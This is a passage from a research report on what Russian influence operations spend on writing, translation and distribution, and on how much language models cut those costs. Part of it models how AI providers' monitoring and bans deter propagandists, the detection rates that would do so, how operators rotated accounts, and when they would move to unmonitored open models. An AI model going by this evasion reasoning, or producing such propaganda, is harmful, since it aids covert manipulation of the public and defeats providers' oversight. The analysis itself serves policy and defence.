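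### What a foreign language added

Better evidence on foreign languages comes from Doppelganger, the campaign of counterfeit news sites that began in 2022. Three Russian organisations ran it under the supervision of the Presidential Administration. The Social Design Agency (SDA) and its sister company, Structura, cloned well-known newspapers, while ANO Dialog invented its own news brands. The student who described his job to explainer.one worked for Dialog and studied at MGIMO, the Moscow university that trains Russia's diplomats.

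He said translators earned 80,000 roubles a month and writers 100,000 to 120,000, plus 15,000 to 20,000 for handling an interview. The work was part-time and remote, and some students posted articles from their phones during lectures. A commentator at Cyber Front Z earned a little over half a translator's pay for several shifts a week in an office. The comparison is loose, since Moscow wages are higher and an article takes longer than a comment, but it suggests that operators paid roughly twice as much for work in a foreign language.

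The cost per article is much less certain. A translator who managed three to five articles a day, 21 days a month, would have cost 760 to 1,270 roubles per article, or about $9 to $15 at the average exchange rate of 2023. But the student also said that authors had to cover 14 or 15 assigned propaganda topics a month, and that he produced only about 150 propaganda articles in all. If those were the articles the sponsor wanted, and the rest was filler about sport and celebrities, each one cost $80 to $100 to write. The student's anonymity is a reason for caution, but his assignments matched leaked internal documents and his texts matched published articles.

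Even so, staffing a whole language was cheap. Dialog had 8 to 12 writers for German or French and one or two for Hebrew. At writers' rates, the German team would have cost between $9,000 and $17,000 a month and the Hebrew team less than $3,000. Moscow could staff these teams because MGIMO teaches 55 languages and its students were glad of the money. The KGB had benefited in the same way from the Japanese that Levchenko learned at university.

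The SDA also bought translations from outside. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), which an FBI agent wrote to seize 32 of the campaign's web domains, mentions at least 27 invoices for translation worth "thousands of U.S. dollars". An invoice from 18 December 2023 listed six files whose names matched articles on fake versions of the Washington Post and Fox News. The agent did not state whether the thousands were for each invoice or for all of them together. The total seems more likely, because if every invoice covered six articles, a total of $5,000 would be about $30 an article, while $5,000 per invoice would be more than $800 an article.

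The SDA's manual for a campaign in Ukraine called for professionally edited articles of 2,000 to 5,000 characters, each with ten comments and three teasers for social media. Operators writing for Western Europe had instructions to sound like "a German to a German" and "a Frenchman to a Frenchman", which requires more than an accurate translation. For the American campaign, the SDA drafted comments in English for invented people "living in a small town".

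The need for translators does not seem to have limited how many countries the SDA targeted. Its head, Ilya Gambashidze, recorded political reasons for focusing on Germany in his notes from a July 2022 meeting with Sergei Kiriyenko, the senior Kremlin official in charge. The participants had persuaded Kiriyenko to target five countries, but he had changed his mind, and they decided to concentrate on Germany because they thought the Germans "more dependent than the French".

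### Writing against distribution

No leaked or legal document splits an operation's whole budget into content and distribution, but several give full or partial figures for one of the two.

| Operation | Writing and translation | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Project Lakhta, January–June 2018 | Wage bill unpublished | $84,000 for Facebook and Instagram advertisements, bloggers and Twitter accounts, or 0.8% of the budget |
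| Doppelganger | Invoices for thousands of dollars, plus staff | At least $338,000 for Meta advertisements in the EU |
| "The Company", January–October 2024 | Not separated | Often over $300,000 a month for placing articles, or about 40% of the budget |

Project Lakhta's 0.8% is a minimum, because Holt gave amounts for only a few items and none for others, such as purchased posts and payments to activists. The figure is also low because the agency's employees built up their accounts' followings by hand, so their wages paid for distribution as well as writing. Software that wrote the posts would have replaced only part of their work.

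Doppelganger depended more on paid distribution, and its distribution costs would have been the same if every post had been free to produce. Search engines generally did not list its cloned sites, and a visitor who typed in the bare address found a blank or error page. Readers had to arrive through links, which the operators spread with fake accounts and advertisements. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) estimated that the operation spent at least $338,000 on Meta's platforms in the EU for about 123,000 clicks, or roughly $2.75 per click, not counting the cost of the articles. The same money would have employed Dialog's German writers for 20 to 36 months. Platforms also kept removing the accounts, and the SDA planned for "perishable" ones that it expected to lose. Another of its projects called for 200 Twitter accounts, four in each American state, with servers inside the United States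 to hide the Russian connection.

The most complete recent financial records come from a network whose members call it the Company. Associates of Prigozhin ran it until his death in 2023, and Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, has since taken over. *Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon and Layan, 2026) analyses 76 leaked documents showing that the Company spent about $750,000 a month in 2024 on operations in Africa and Latin America. In August 2024, one project had a budget of $340,000 for placing articles, videos and social media posts.

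The prices the Company paid for articles varied enormously. A journalist in the Central African Republic received $50 an article, and three articles earned him more than his usual monthly salary. Placements cost up to $600 in Benin and $2,500 in Argentina, and one article about Libya cost $10,000. Such a fee may also cover the writing, but most of it surely pays for access to the journalist's outlet. At Doppelganger's wages, translating an article would have cost about 2% of the top price in Benin and about 0.5% of the top price in Argentina. In May 2024 the Company also set aside nearly $100,000, partly to run Radio Lengo Songo, a station in Bangui that an operator later supplied with material written with Claude.

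The Company had 98 operatives on its payroll by May 2024, including many who travelled abroad to cultivate politicians and editors. It also had 34 specialists, some of whom may have been among the 98, monitoring 15 countries from Saint Petersburg. Language models could help with the specialists' reports, but they cannot replace operatives who meet people in places like Bamako.

Other documents suggest a similar pattern but don't give totals. In November 2026 hackers published files from the devices of John Mark Dougan, an American in Russia and an architect of the Storm-1516 campaign. Hock (2026) reported in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* that an associate whom earlier reports had tied to Russian military intelligence regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running fake websites in 2022 and 2023. Dougan did not need a translator for English. The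 campaign also relied on a network of influencers to spread its stories.

A leaked SVR plan from 2022, Project Kylo, proposed hiring up to 100 people at about $108 each to stage protests that operators could film, according to Business Insider. One such protest would have cost nearly as much as a student translator earned in a year. The plan also put the price of manipulating a Western internet user at about $3 a month. That figure should probably be treated as a sales pitch, since it is hard to see how anyone could have known it.

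### Reports to the client

Contractors' claims about their own output need the same scepticism. VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet, obtained SDA records from 2024 that listed "ideologists", eight "commentators" and a "bot farm operator". The agency claimed that its "Russian Digital Army" had generated 33.9 million comments in the first four months of that year, along with 39,899 "content units". That is about 280,000 comments a day, which would have taken 1,400 people working every day at Cyber Front Z's quota. The SDA had earlier planned 60,000 comments a month for France and Germany combined, less than a hundredth of the rate it now claimed. If these comments existed, bots must have posted nearly all of them, and bots can repeat a few sentences endlessly without a translator or language model.

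The SDA had good reason to report large numbers, because its client, the Presidential Administration, reviewed its reports and metrics. It even presented its exposure as an achievement. An SDA document obtained by the U.S. Department of Justice summarised 15 publications about Doppelganger, including work by Meta, the Washington Post and Le Monde, and concluded that Western countries were "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project". The journalists and officials who exposed the campaign had unintentionally given the agency evidence it could cite, which fits Pamment and Tsurtsumia's finding that it exploited countermeasures to strengthen its position.

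Peruchon and Layan found that the Company's staff also took credit for other organisations' achievements and passed over their own failures. In Namibia, the staff forged a letter implying that Britain was secretly financing the opposition, and estimated that the story had reached 1.7 million people on social media. Outsiders can verify that the story prompted an official denial, but the claim that it discredited the opposition comes from the operators themselves.

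Payrolls and invoices are therefore the most trustworthy part of these collections. Khusyaynova had to submit budgets roughly every month to the companies that released the money, and she complained when a payment was late. She might have padded a budget, but she had little reason to invent a Facebook bill. Court papers are selective because prosecutors choose what to quote, and an affidavit for a seizure warrant needs to establish only probable cause. Neither kind of document can establish whether a reader changed their mind. The SDA tracked public opinion in its target countries on dashboards and treated shifts as a measure of success, but German opinion on Ukraine also responds to gas prices, elections and the war itself.

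### Plans for 2026

More SDA files leaked in 2026. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show*, described 73 of them, dating from May 2023 to April 2026, in which the agency planned networks of reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks. By September, Siskind (2026), in *Russia's AI Blueprint Exposes an Authoritarian Playbook*, was citing a leaked trove of Russian documents to warn that the United States would be the next target. The most useful file on costs is a list of projects, published in English in *Projects 2026* on Khodorkovsky's blog. It contains monthly quotas but no prices for people or AI.

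One project, "Russian Wave", requires 200 long articles and 200 news items a month, all translated and adapted for both France and Germany, which makes 800 translated texts. At the student's rate of three to five a day, the SDA would need 8 to 13 translators, who would cost between 600,000 and a little over a million roubles a month, or $7,000 to $12,000 at 2023 exchange rates. Free translation could save the project roughly that much at most. This would be a real saving for a small contractor, but the plan also calls for 500 illustrations and 100 posts per country on each of five platforms.

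The fake think tank involves even less original writing. The SDA had launched it in English and intended to add German, French and Spanish versions. Of about 230 texts a month across the four sites, around 200 would rework or summarize other institutes' reports. Language models are good at this, and the agency could plausibly use one for most of it.

The largest project by volume is a set of Wikipedia-style sites. The SDA said its German database held more than 200,000 pages and its Armenian one more than 50,000, but it planned to edit only 100 articles a month in each, or about 0.05% of the German pages. The rest would serve as cover, and copying an encyclopedia costs almost nothing with or without AI. The plan sets higher targets for getting the edited articles noticed, with 200 search promotions a month and 500 rounds of "training" AI platforms on them. In Armenia, a web host suspended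 three such sites, and Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, whom Russian operators had been trying to discredit, won the June election decisively.

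## Tests and market data: the price and quality of machine translation

The Social Design Agency's plan for France and Germany calls for 800 translated texts a month, which students could supply for $7,000 to $12,000. A language model would translate them for less than $100 if the texts averaged 500 words. Whether the agency could do without the students depends on how good the translations are and whether somebody who reads French or German still has to check them.

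### The price of ten translations

Professional translators usually charge by the word. Rates vary with the language and the subject, but 12 US cents a word is fairly typical for a common European language. Language model providers charge by the token, a chunk of text that is often shorter than a word. Five hundred English words come to about 670 tokens, and the same text in most other languages takes more.

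The table below shows the cost of translating one 500-word article into ten languages. It uses Anthropic's late-2025 prices for Claude Opus 4.5, which were $5 per million tokens the model reads and $25 per million it writes. Many models cost far less. The estimate allows 100 tokens for instructions, 1,000 for each translation and 2,000 for reasoning, the working notes many models write before they answer. Customers pay for reasoning tokens too.

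| | Per language | Ten languages | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translator | 500 words | 5,000 words | $0.12 a word | $600 |
| Model: article and instructions | 770 tokens | 7,700 tokens | $5 per million | $0.04 |
| Model: reasoning | 2,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens | $25 per million | $0.50 |
| Model: translation | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | $25 per million | $0.25 |
| Model: total | 3,770 tokens | 37,700 tokens | | $0.79 |

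The professional costs about 760 times as much. The token counts behind this figure are guesses, but real usage is in the same range. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to translate 3,277 documents across 16 language pairs. With a plain instruction, the model used 3.13 million tokens, or about 955 per document. A prompt that also asked for an analysis of the source and included five worked examples raised this to about 2,980 per document. Many of the documents were short, so an article might need more tokens. Still, the whole run with the plain instruction would have cost at most $78 at the prices above.

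Doppelganger's student translators cost $9 to $15 per article, so a contractor in Moscow would have paid $90 to $150 for ten translations, not $600. A model still eliminates more than 99% of that cost, but the dollar saving is only about a seventh to a quarter of what a customer of professional translators would save.

At eight cents a translation, the cost of checking matters much more than the price of the model. If a professional post-edited all ten translations at half the full rate, the bill would be about $301, and the customer would save half the original cost instead of nearly all of it. Whether an operator can skip post-editing depends largely on the quality of the output.

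### How judges score translations

The best public evidence on quality comes from WMT, a yearly machine translation conference that runs a contest between systems. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) evaluated 60 systems, including commercial language models that the organisers tested themselves. People judged the leading systems' translations for 16 language pairs. For 15 of these pairs, they also scored a professional human translation, known as the reference, in the same way.

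For most language pairs, the judges were professional translators. They read passages of about 100 words, marked each error as minor or major, and then scored the whole passage from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first is meant to make the scores more consistent. For English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, judges also put each error in a category, and a formula turned the errors into a score.

The organisers deliberately chose difficult texts. The English news texts were opinion pieces, which tend to be more literary than ordinary reporting, and the social media threads came from Mastodon, a network similar to X. This makes the contest more useful for this report than most translation tests, because influence operations also produce a lot of opinion writing and social media posts.

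Judges often disagree. In the 2025 contest, the correlation between different judges' scores for the same passages was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for Chinese. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, asked ten annotators to score the same Chinese and English translations for *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on its translation model. The standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged nearly 16 points out of 100. Averages over several hundred passages vary less, but a gap of a point or two between systems may not reflect a real difference in quality.

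### Where models match the human reference

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in 2025. It was in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs, and in ten of them it matched or beat the human reference translation. The human reference was in the top group for six of 15 pairs. The table gives some of the scores for translation from English.

| Into | Human reference | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
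| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 75.9 |
| Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 90.0 |
| Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 85.6 |
| Bhojpuri (northern India) | 92.6 | 94.9 | 83.2 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 79.3 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 53.0 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 47.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 | 55.7 |

The choice of model mattered much more in the smaller languages. Claude 4 was 7.5 points behind Gemini in Russian but 30 points behind in Icelandic. An operator who picked the wrong model would have produced passable Russian but might not have known that the Icelandic was poor.

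"Better than the human reference" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. Professionals produced the references, but without the repeated editing that a published book or a sworn legal translation gets. The Russian reference ranked around tenth, but it was probably weaker than what a good Russian translator can produce. For a covert operation, the alternative to machine translation is often a native writer who starts from scratch rather than a human translator.

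The 2026 contest results look less favourable to machine translation. Kanojia and colleagues, who took part, recomputed the rankings from the human scores that the organisers released. Human translation from scratch came first overall. Human post-editing came second when every document counted equally, but eighth, behind six of the competing systems, when every passage did. The field included newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

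The 2026 results are too limited to conclude that models got worse relative to people. Only six pairs had human versions that year, including English to Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, where the human reference had also won outright in 2025. There was no human version for English to Russian or Ukrainian, where Gemini had beaten the reference. The judges also scored different systems on different sets of passages, so Kanojia and colleagues treat the overall ranking as merely descriptive. People are still ahead in some pairs and may well be behind in others.

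Software that scores translations produces different results again. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) used a language model as the judge, which ranked from-scratch human translations in the middle. They suggest that such a judge may prefer polished text or penalise the freer choices people make when translating from scratch. This is a reason to be careful with results that rest on AI judges alone, which include most results for the newest models.

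### Languages with less text

Low-resource languages used to be the obvious limit on machine translation, and for older or smaller systems they still are. Tencent tested its own models and many others on a public set of sentences in 33 main languages and 64 lower-resource ones. Two AI judges scored the translations out of 100. These are the averages for translation to and from English:

| System | Main languages | 64 lower-resource languages |
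|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| Gemini 4 | 94.6 | 94.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 |
| Hy-MT3 (largest version) | 94.8 | 92.7 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 |
| Hy-MT2 (largest version) | 92.1 | 67.8 |

On these figures, the leading models have almost closed the gap. Tencent's own system improved by 25 points in one generation, and it is cheap to run because it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. An operator may therefore not need a leading American model to write in a small language.

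The scores are probably too high, however. One of the two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also one of the translators tested, and it got the highest score on the lower-resource languages, 96.6. The test sentences have been public since 2022, so models may have seen them in training. AI judges are also weaker in lower-resource languages. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the Canadian company Cohere used an AI judge to train its translation model, the results in a few of these languages got worse. Scores also vary with the AI scoring method. For translation between Mandarin and five other languages, including Tibetan and Uyghur, Tencent's method gave GPT-6.1 Sol 92 points and another gave it 72.

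There is less evidence from human judges, but it is fairly encouraging. In the 2026 contest, six of the strongest systems averaged about 82 points in Armenian, 81 or 82 in Kazakh and 77 in Belarusian, going by the gaps that Kanojia and colleagues report. No human translations existed for these language pairs, and scores from different judges in different languages are hard to compare, so the scores don't show how far the models are behind a professional translator.

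Some test results are unreliable. In 2025 Gemini scored 9.8 out of 100 in Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, and the human reference scored 9.6. When judges give a professional's work fewer than 10 points and their scores barely correlate with each other (0.17), either the reference was very poor or the scoring did not work. The result therefore doesn't show that models can write good Maasai.

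Kanojia and colleagues had seven models translate each document and used scoring software to choose the best version. In about 145 of the 3,277 cases, the software chose fluent text in the wrong language, a failure that an operator could easily miss. Of 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. Of 198 that should have been in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. The best freely downloadable model produced far more of these mistakes than the best closed one.

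A Russian operator would recognise Russian, and many Kazakhs could read it. A Chinese operator who knew neither language might publish the Russian text without noticing the mistake. A free program that identifies languages let the researchers remove every mistake of this kind. Subtler mistranslations are much harder to detect. The three scoring programs the researchers tested agreed with human judges about which of two translations was better only 56 to 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

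### Errors that survive fluency

Readers could recognize the output of older translation software by its broken sentences. Language models write smooth sentences even when they get the meaning wrong, so their errors are harder to spot for anyone who can't read both languages. Tencent examined 5,000 translations of real-world text by its previous model and found at least one accuracy problem in 56% of them. In 21%, the model had left something out or added something. Its new model cut the share with mistranslations by 43% and the share with omissions or additions by 74%, which still left errors fairly common.

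Cohere asked human judges to check one strong system, though not its best, in nine widely spoken languages. The judges found at least one major error in 24% of the translated passages from the 2026 contest. The share ranged from 11.5% in Italian and 13.9% in French to 34.9% in Arabic and 37.1% in German. The overall share was 15.8% on the easier texts from 2024.

At these rates, if a 500-word article consists of five passages and errors are independent, three-quarters of articles would contain at least one major error (1 − 0.76⁵), as would nine in ten German ones. The real figures are surely lower, because errors cluster in difficult passages and most propaganda is easier to translate than texts chosen for their difficulty. Professionals also make mistakes by this standard. Kanojia and colleagues counted 0.30 major errors per passage in the from-scratch human translations of 2026, or one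 or two in a 500-word article. Their own machine translations, which they had chosen with the unreliable scoring software, had 0.55 per passage.

Errors in idiom, tone and formality matter more to an influence operation than is clear from average quality scores. In Cohere's early human tests, its model struggled with all three. Many languages require choices that English doesn't, such as between a formal and an informal word for "you". A Polish or Korean comment that addresses a friend formally can be grammatically perfect and still sound wrong. Cohere responded by training the model on real social media posts in eight languages, labeled by formality, and on tens of thousands of sentences with idioms. An operator can also tell a model which tone to use, if the operator knows which is right.

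Political vocabulary presents a similar problem. Cohere's model used the prescribed term about 90% of the time when it received a glossary, but somebody has to write the glossary. "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them" is the title of a paper by the organisers of WMT's 2026 terminology contest, according to the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*. Whoever let "the Svetofor coalition" into an article about German politics could have fixed it with one line of instructions, but only if they had known that Germans say *Ampelkoalition*. A model trained on plenty of German news might get this right without instructions, and newer models probably do so more often.

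Dialect produced the worst failures in the 2025 contest. One system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic ranking for Egyptian Arabic, but human judges gave it 3.2 out of 100. Several others scored below 4. These systems most likely wrote standard Arabic, the formal language of newspapers and official speeches, when the task called for the Arabic that Egyptians speak. Standard Arabic would be fine for a news article but absurd in a comment supposedly written by a Cairo commuter. The failure was avoidable even then, since OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 77.0, just behind the human reference.

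None of these scores measure how convincing a text is. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues were surprised that literary texts got the highest scores, and suggested that judges who look for errors may reward a translation that is technically correct but loses the author's voice. An influence operation might need the voice more than the accuracy, particularly if it is making up the facts. Only experiments on readers can show whether they notice or mind the loss of voice.

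### What cheap translation did to translators

Ordinary customers, like operators, choose between paying a person and accepting what a machine produces. Many seem to have chosen machine translation well before ChatGPT. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Frey and Llanos-Paredes compared 695 local labour markets in the United States and found that translator employment grew more slowly where more people used Google Translate. Each extra percentage point of use was associated with about 0.7 percentage points less growth. They estimate that the country would otherwise have gained about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023.

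These jobs were never created, which is different from mass layoffs, and most of the period predates language models. Places where people use Google Translate a lot may differ in other ways that affect demand for translators. Evidence on pay is weaker. When the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, surveyed its members in January 2024, 36% of translators said they had lost work to generative AI and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey.

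A weaker market for translators could make human checking cheaper for an influence operation too, since a contractor who wants someone to check a German text may find more applicants willing to work for less. This would slightly narrow the cost gap between machine-only and reviewed text, though nobody seems to have measured the effect.

### What happened on eBay

The jobs data show that people substitute machines for translators, but the best evidence on how communication changes when language stops being an obstacle comes from online shopping. In 2014 eBay began translating listings in real time with its own machine learning system, according to ITIF's *AI-driven machine translation increased eBay’s international trade by 18 percent* (2018). The system also translated buyers' search queries, as NBER's *AI Improves Translation, Facilitates International Trade* explains, so a Spanish speaker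 could search in Spanish and find goods an American had listed in English.

eBay introduced the system for some languages before others, and this gave economists a natural experiment. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019), in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, looked at American exports on the site to Spanish-speaking Latin America. If these grew faster after the change than exports to countries that the change did not affect, better translation was the likely reason. eBay had used a cruder translator before, so the study measures the effect of improving translation, and going from no translation at all might have had a larger one.

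Exports rose by 10.9%, according to the published version. The 2018 working paper had put the increase at 17.5%, which is where ITIF's "18 percent" comes from, and the older number still circulates. The effect varied between products and buyers in ways consistent with translation having become less of a burden. SciTechDaily reported that Brynjolfsson compared the increase to making the world 26% smaller. eBay supplied the data, and at least one of the economists disclosed a financial relationship. But the design is strong, and a sale is much harder to misinterpret than a click or a "like".

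So language was a barrier, and software that was primitive by today's standards lowered it enough to change what people did. Covert persuasion may benefit less. eBay's buyers were already looking for something, such as a camera lens or a pair of shoes, and the language difference made it harder to buy from a seller who had it. An influence operation's audience has not asked for its material and usually has plenty to read already. Germans can find many opinions about Ukraine in German, and a translated article has to compete with all of them.

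Shoppers also don't mind that a seller is foreign, and eBay shows them where an item will ship from. An influence operation has to hide its origin, so it needs accounts and outlets that look local, which translation doesn't supply. Better translation raised exports by a tenth on a site that already had millions of visitors, a search engine, a payment system and a way to get a refund. A new fake news site has no equivalent of these, even if its German is perfect.

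Trade may be a better guide for languages with little news or entertainment of their own, where people look for material and fail to find it. A decent free news service in such a language could attract readers just by being available, as eBay's American sellers attracted Latin American buyers. The quality of machine translation also tends to be least certain in these languages.

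## Cost models: what translation saves per post and per campaign

A language model can translate a news article for eight cents, but an operation still has to pay someone to write the original and, if it is careful, someone to check the translation. Musser's 2023 analysis appears to be the only published attempt to estimate what a model saves once that labour is counted. It covers short social media posts in a single language, so estimating the savings from translation requires extending it.

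### When a model is cheaper than a writer

If a writer earns w dollars an hour and produces L posts an hour, each post costs w/L dollars. With the troll-farm wages and quotas that Musser collected, the cost per post ranges from 6 cents to $1.91 and averages 44 cents.

If a model drafts the posts, a person only has to prompt it, read the drafts and pick the good ones. Three more quantities describe this:

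- α, the review speed-up, is how many times faster a person can generate and review a draft than write a post from scratch.
- p, the usable-output rate, is the share of drafts that the operator can post, as they are or after a light edit.
- IC, the inference cost, is the price of running the model for one draft.

Each draft costs w/(αL) in wages plus IC. An operator who can use only a fraction p of the drafts goes through 1/p of them for every post, so the model is cheaper when

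(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

For example, a writer who earns $6 an hour and writes 15 posts an hour costs 40 cents a post. If reviewing is six times faster than writing and the model costs a cent per draft, each reviewed draft costs 7.7 cents. An operator who throws away half of the drafts pays about 15 cents per published post.

Running the model costs so little that using it saves money roughly when p > 1/α, where p is the share of drafts that are usable and α is how many times faster a person reviews a draft than writes one. Someone who reviews six times faster than they write breaks even when one draft in six is usable.

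Nobody knows the true values for a real operation, so Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from plausible ranges and calculated the result for each, a method called Monte Carlo simulation.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage (w) | $1.41–9.53 | Russian troll farms |
| Posts written per hour (L) | 5–25 | Russian troll farms |
| Review speed-up (α) | 2–10 | Programmers using AI to complete code |
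| Running the model, per draft (IC) | $0.0006–0.024 | 2023 prices, with a margin for operators who run their own model |

On average, the model broke even at p = 0.25, and 95% of the simulations fell between 0.12 and 0.51. The speed-up, α, accounts for most of that spread and also has the weakest basis. One of the studies behind it found that programmers at Google saved 6% of their time while accepting a quarter of the AI's suggestions, which implies an α of about 4.3. Checking whether a German comment sounds German may be faster or slower than checking code, and it requires a reviewer who can read German.

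AI companies can reduce the share of requests that produce usable propaganda by training their models to refuse. But they would have to block or spoil about three requests in four before human writers became cheaper again. That estimate is optimistic, because an operator can recognise a refusal in a second or two. A request to translate an angry comment about gas prices also looks harmless, which makes it hard to block.

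### Ten million posts

Musser's best-known result is for a campaign of ten million posts and a model whose drafts are usable 75% of the time. The operator saves about $3 million on average, or over 67% of the cost of the content. In 95% of the simulations, the savings are between $430,000 and $9.4 million.

Musser estimated from the data Twitter released on state-linked accounts between 2018 and 2021 that only Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had posted more than ten million tweets. Russia had posted about 5 million, on which a model would have saved around $1.5 million. Project Lakhta spent that much every six or seven weeks. The true figure for Russia would be higher, since Twitter caught only some of the accounts and Russian operators were also active on other platforms. On the other hand, a language model would save practically nothing on some of the tweets in the data, because many of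 the Egyptian and Saudi accounts automatically posted verses from the Quran.

The average of 44 cents is also less reliable than it looks. Musser sampled wages and output independently, although Cyber Front Z combined low wages with a high quota and the Internet Research Agency combined better pay with a low one. Calculated separately, the cost is 6 to 14 cents per comment at Cyber Front Z and 46 cents to $1.91 per tweet at the agency. The average falls between these ranges, so it represents neither job. The higher range is likely the better guide to foreign-language work, since the agency's staff wrote in English. For someone commenting in their own language, 44 cents is surely too high, and at 10 cents a comment the saving on ten million posts would be well under $1 million.

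Sponsors who only wanted a large volume of comments could already buy them for less than the cheapest post in the simulations. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* mentions a 2022 study in which about ten euros bought 200 fake comments on a typical post, or roughly 5 cents each, including the account. Comments at that price were presumably generic, so they are a poor substitute for 200 different people arguing about Ukraine in good French.

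### Cheaper models since 2023

GPT-4, the most expensive model in the 2023 analysis, cost $60 per million tokens of output. In late 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol and, at a discounted rate, $0.25 for GPT-6 Luna. At these prices, a 40-token post costs 0.16 cents with Astra, 0.04 cents with Sol and 0.001 cents with Luna.

Two thousand tokens of reasoning notes would add 2 cents at Sol's price, many times the price of the post. But operators can spread the notes over a batch. A Kenyan operator whom Anthropic caught asked Claude for exactly 50 tweets at a time. If the same 2,000 tokens covered all 50, they would add 0.04 cents per tweet at Sol's price.

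These price cuts make surprisingly little difference. The table applies the averages of the 2023 ranges to ten million posts.

| Method | Cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | $4.4 million | |
| Model at 2023 prices, with review, p = 0.75 | $1.3 million | $3.1 million |
| Free model, with review, p = 0.75 | $1.2 million | $3.2 million |
| Free model, with review, p = 0.95 | $0.9 million | $3.5 million |
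| Model at $0.001 a post, no review | $10,000 | $4.4 million |

Making the model free adds about 5% to the saving, because nearly all of the remaining cost is the reviewer's wages. Using a better model saves more, and dropping the reviewer saves the most. Musser thought in 2023 that few operators would drop the reviewer, except where they only wanted to distract people and the quality of each post didn't matter.

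In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) studied 2,646 French articles from CopyCop, the network of fake news sites that carries much of Storm-1516's material. They used an AI model to search the articles for traces of the operators' instructions and found them on 50 of the 84 sites. The 238 affected articles, 9% of the total, contained leftovers such as stray English or remarks by the model that wrote them about its own work. One included a ten-point checklist confirming that all mention of other media had been removed and that Putin was portrayed positively, which suggests that nobody read the article before it was published.

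### What monitoring adds

A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and close the accounts responsible. In the 2023 analysis, every draft has the same chance, λ, of getting the operator banned, and each ban takes a worker between half an hour and two hours to get around. At the average wage, this comes to $6.84 per ban. Unusable drafts can also trigger a ban, so ten million posts at p = 0.75 require 13.3 million drafts, each of which could get the operator banned. Multiplying these averages gives the following costs.

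| Chance of detection per draft | Expected bans | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13,000 | $91,000, or 3% of the saving |
| 1% | 133,000 | $910,000, or 30% of the saving |
| 10% | 1.3 million | $9.1 million, so the operator returns to human writers |

At a 10% detection rate, the operator loses the whole $3 million saving but no more, because it can always hire writers instead. Musser found that a detection rate of about 4% (range 0.9% to 12%) would be enough to deter the operator completely.

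Real detection rates seem to be far lower. LKM, the French advertising agency, published at least 8,913 articles with Claude before Anthropic removed its account, a detection rate of about 0.01% per article. An operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts while producing at least 3,300 headlines, stories and image prompts. Even if every change of account had followed a ban, the rate would be no more than 0.9% per item, and the operator probably changed accounts before getting caught.

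However, the 2023 analysis also uses a very low cost for each ban. A company that banned the same propagandist 133,000 times would very likely learn to recognise them. Anthropic bans the organisation behind an operation as well as the account, builds detectors for the operation's habits and passes its web domains and account names to other companies. LKM stood to lose some 70 sites and more than 300 accounts on X. Phone verification for the replacement accounts would cost about $30 at the average price the University of Cambridge team found, but the operator would also lose whatever followers and search rankings the old accounts and sites had earned.

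Rare detection can deter an operator as well as frequent detection if each instance costs the operator more. If a company detects one draft in 10,000, each detection has to cost the operator about $2,300 to cancel the saving. Losing an established network could plausibly cost that much, but opening a new chatbot account would not.

### When open models are nearly as good

Operators who dislike the monitoring can download an open model and run it themselves, where no AI company sees the prompts. They put up with monitoring only as long as it costs less than the extra drafts they would have to discard with the open model. If the closed model's usable-output rate is p₁ and the open model's is p₂, they stay with the closed model while

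Pλ < (w/(αL) + IC) × (p₁ − p₂)/p₂

where P is the cost of a ban. The last fraction is how much better the closed model is, and as it approaches zero, so does the amount of monitoring an operator will tolerate. Musser calculated that if an open model performs 90% as well as a closed one, and both produce usable drafts more than half the time, a detection rate of about 0.2% is enough to make the operator switch. The most that monitoring could then cost a campaign of ten million posts is under $250,000.

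The same analysis elsewhere gives a cost of $740,000 when the closed model is at 75% and the open one is at 70%. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, since a narrower gap should mean a smaller cost. Putting the average values into the formula gives about $96,000, or 3% of what the operator saves by using a model at all.

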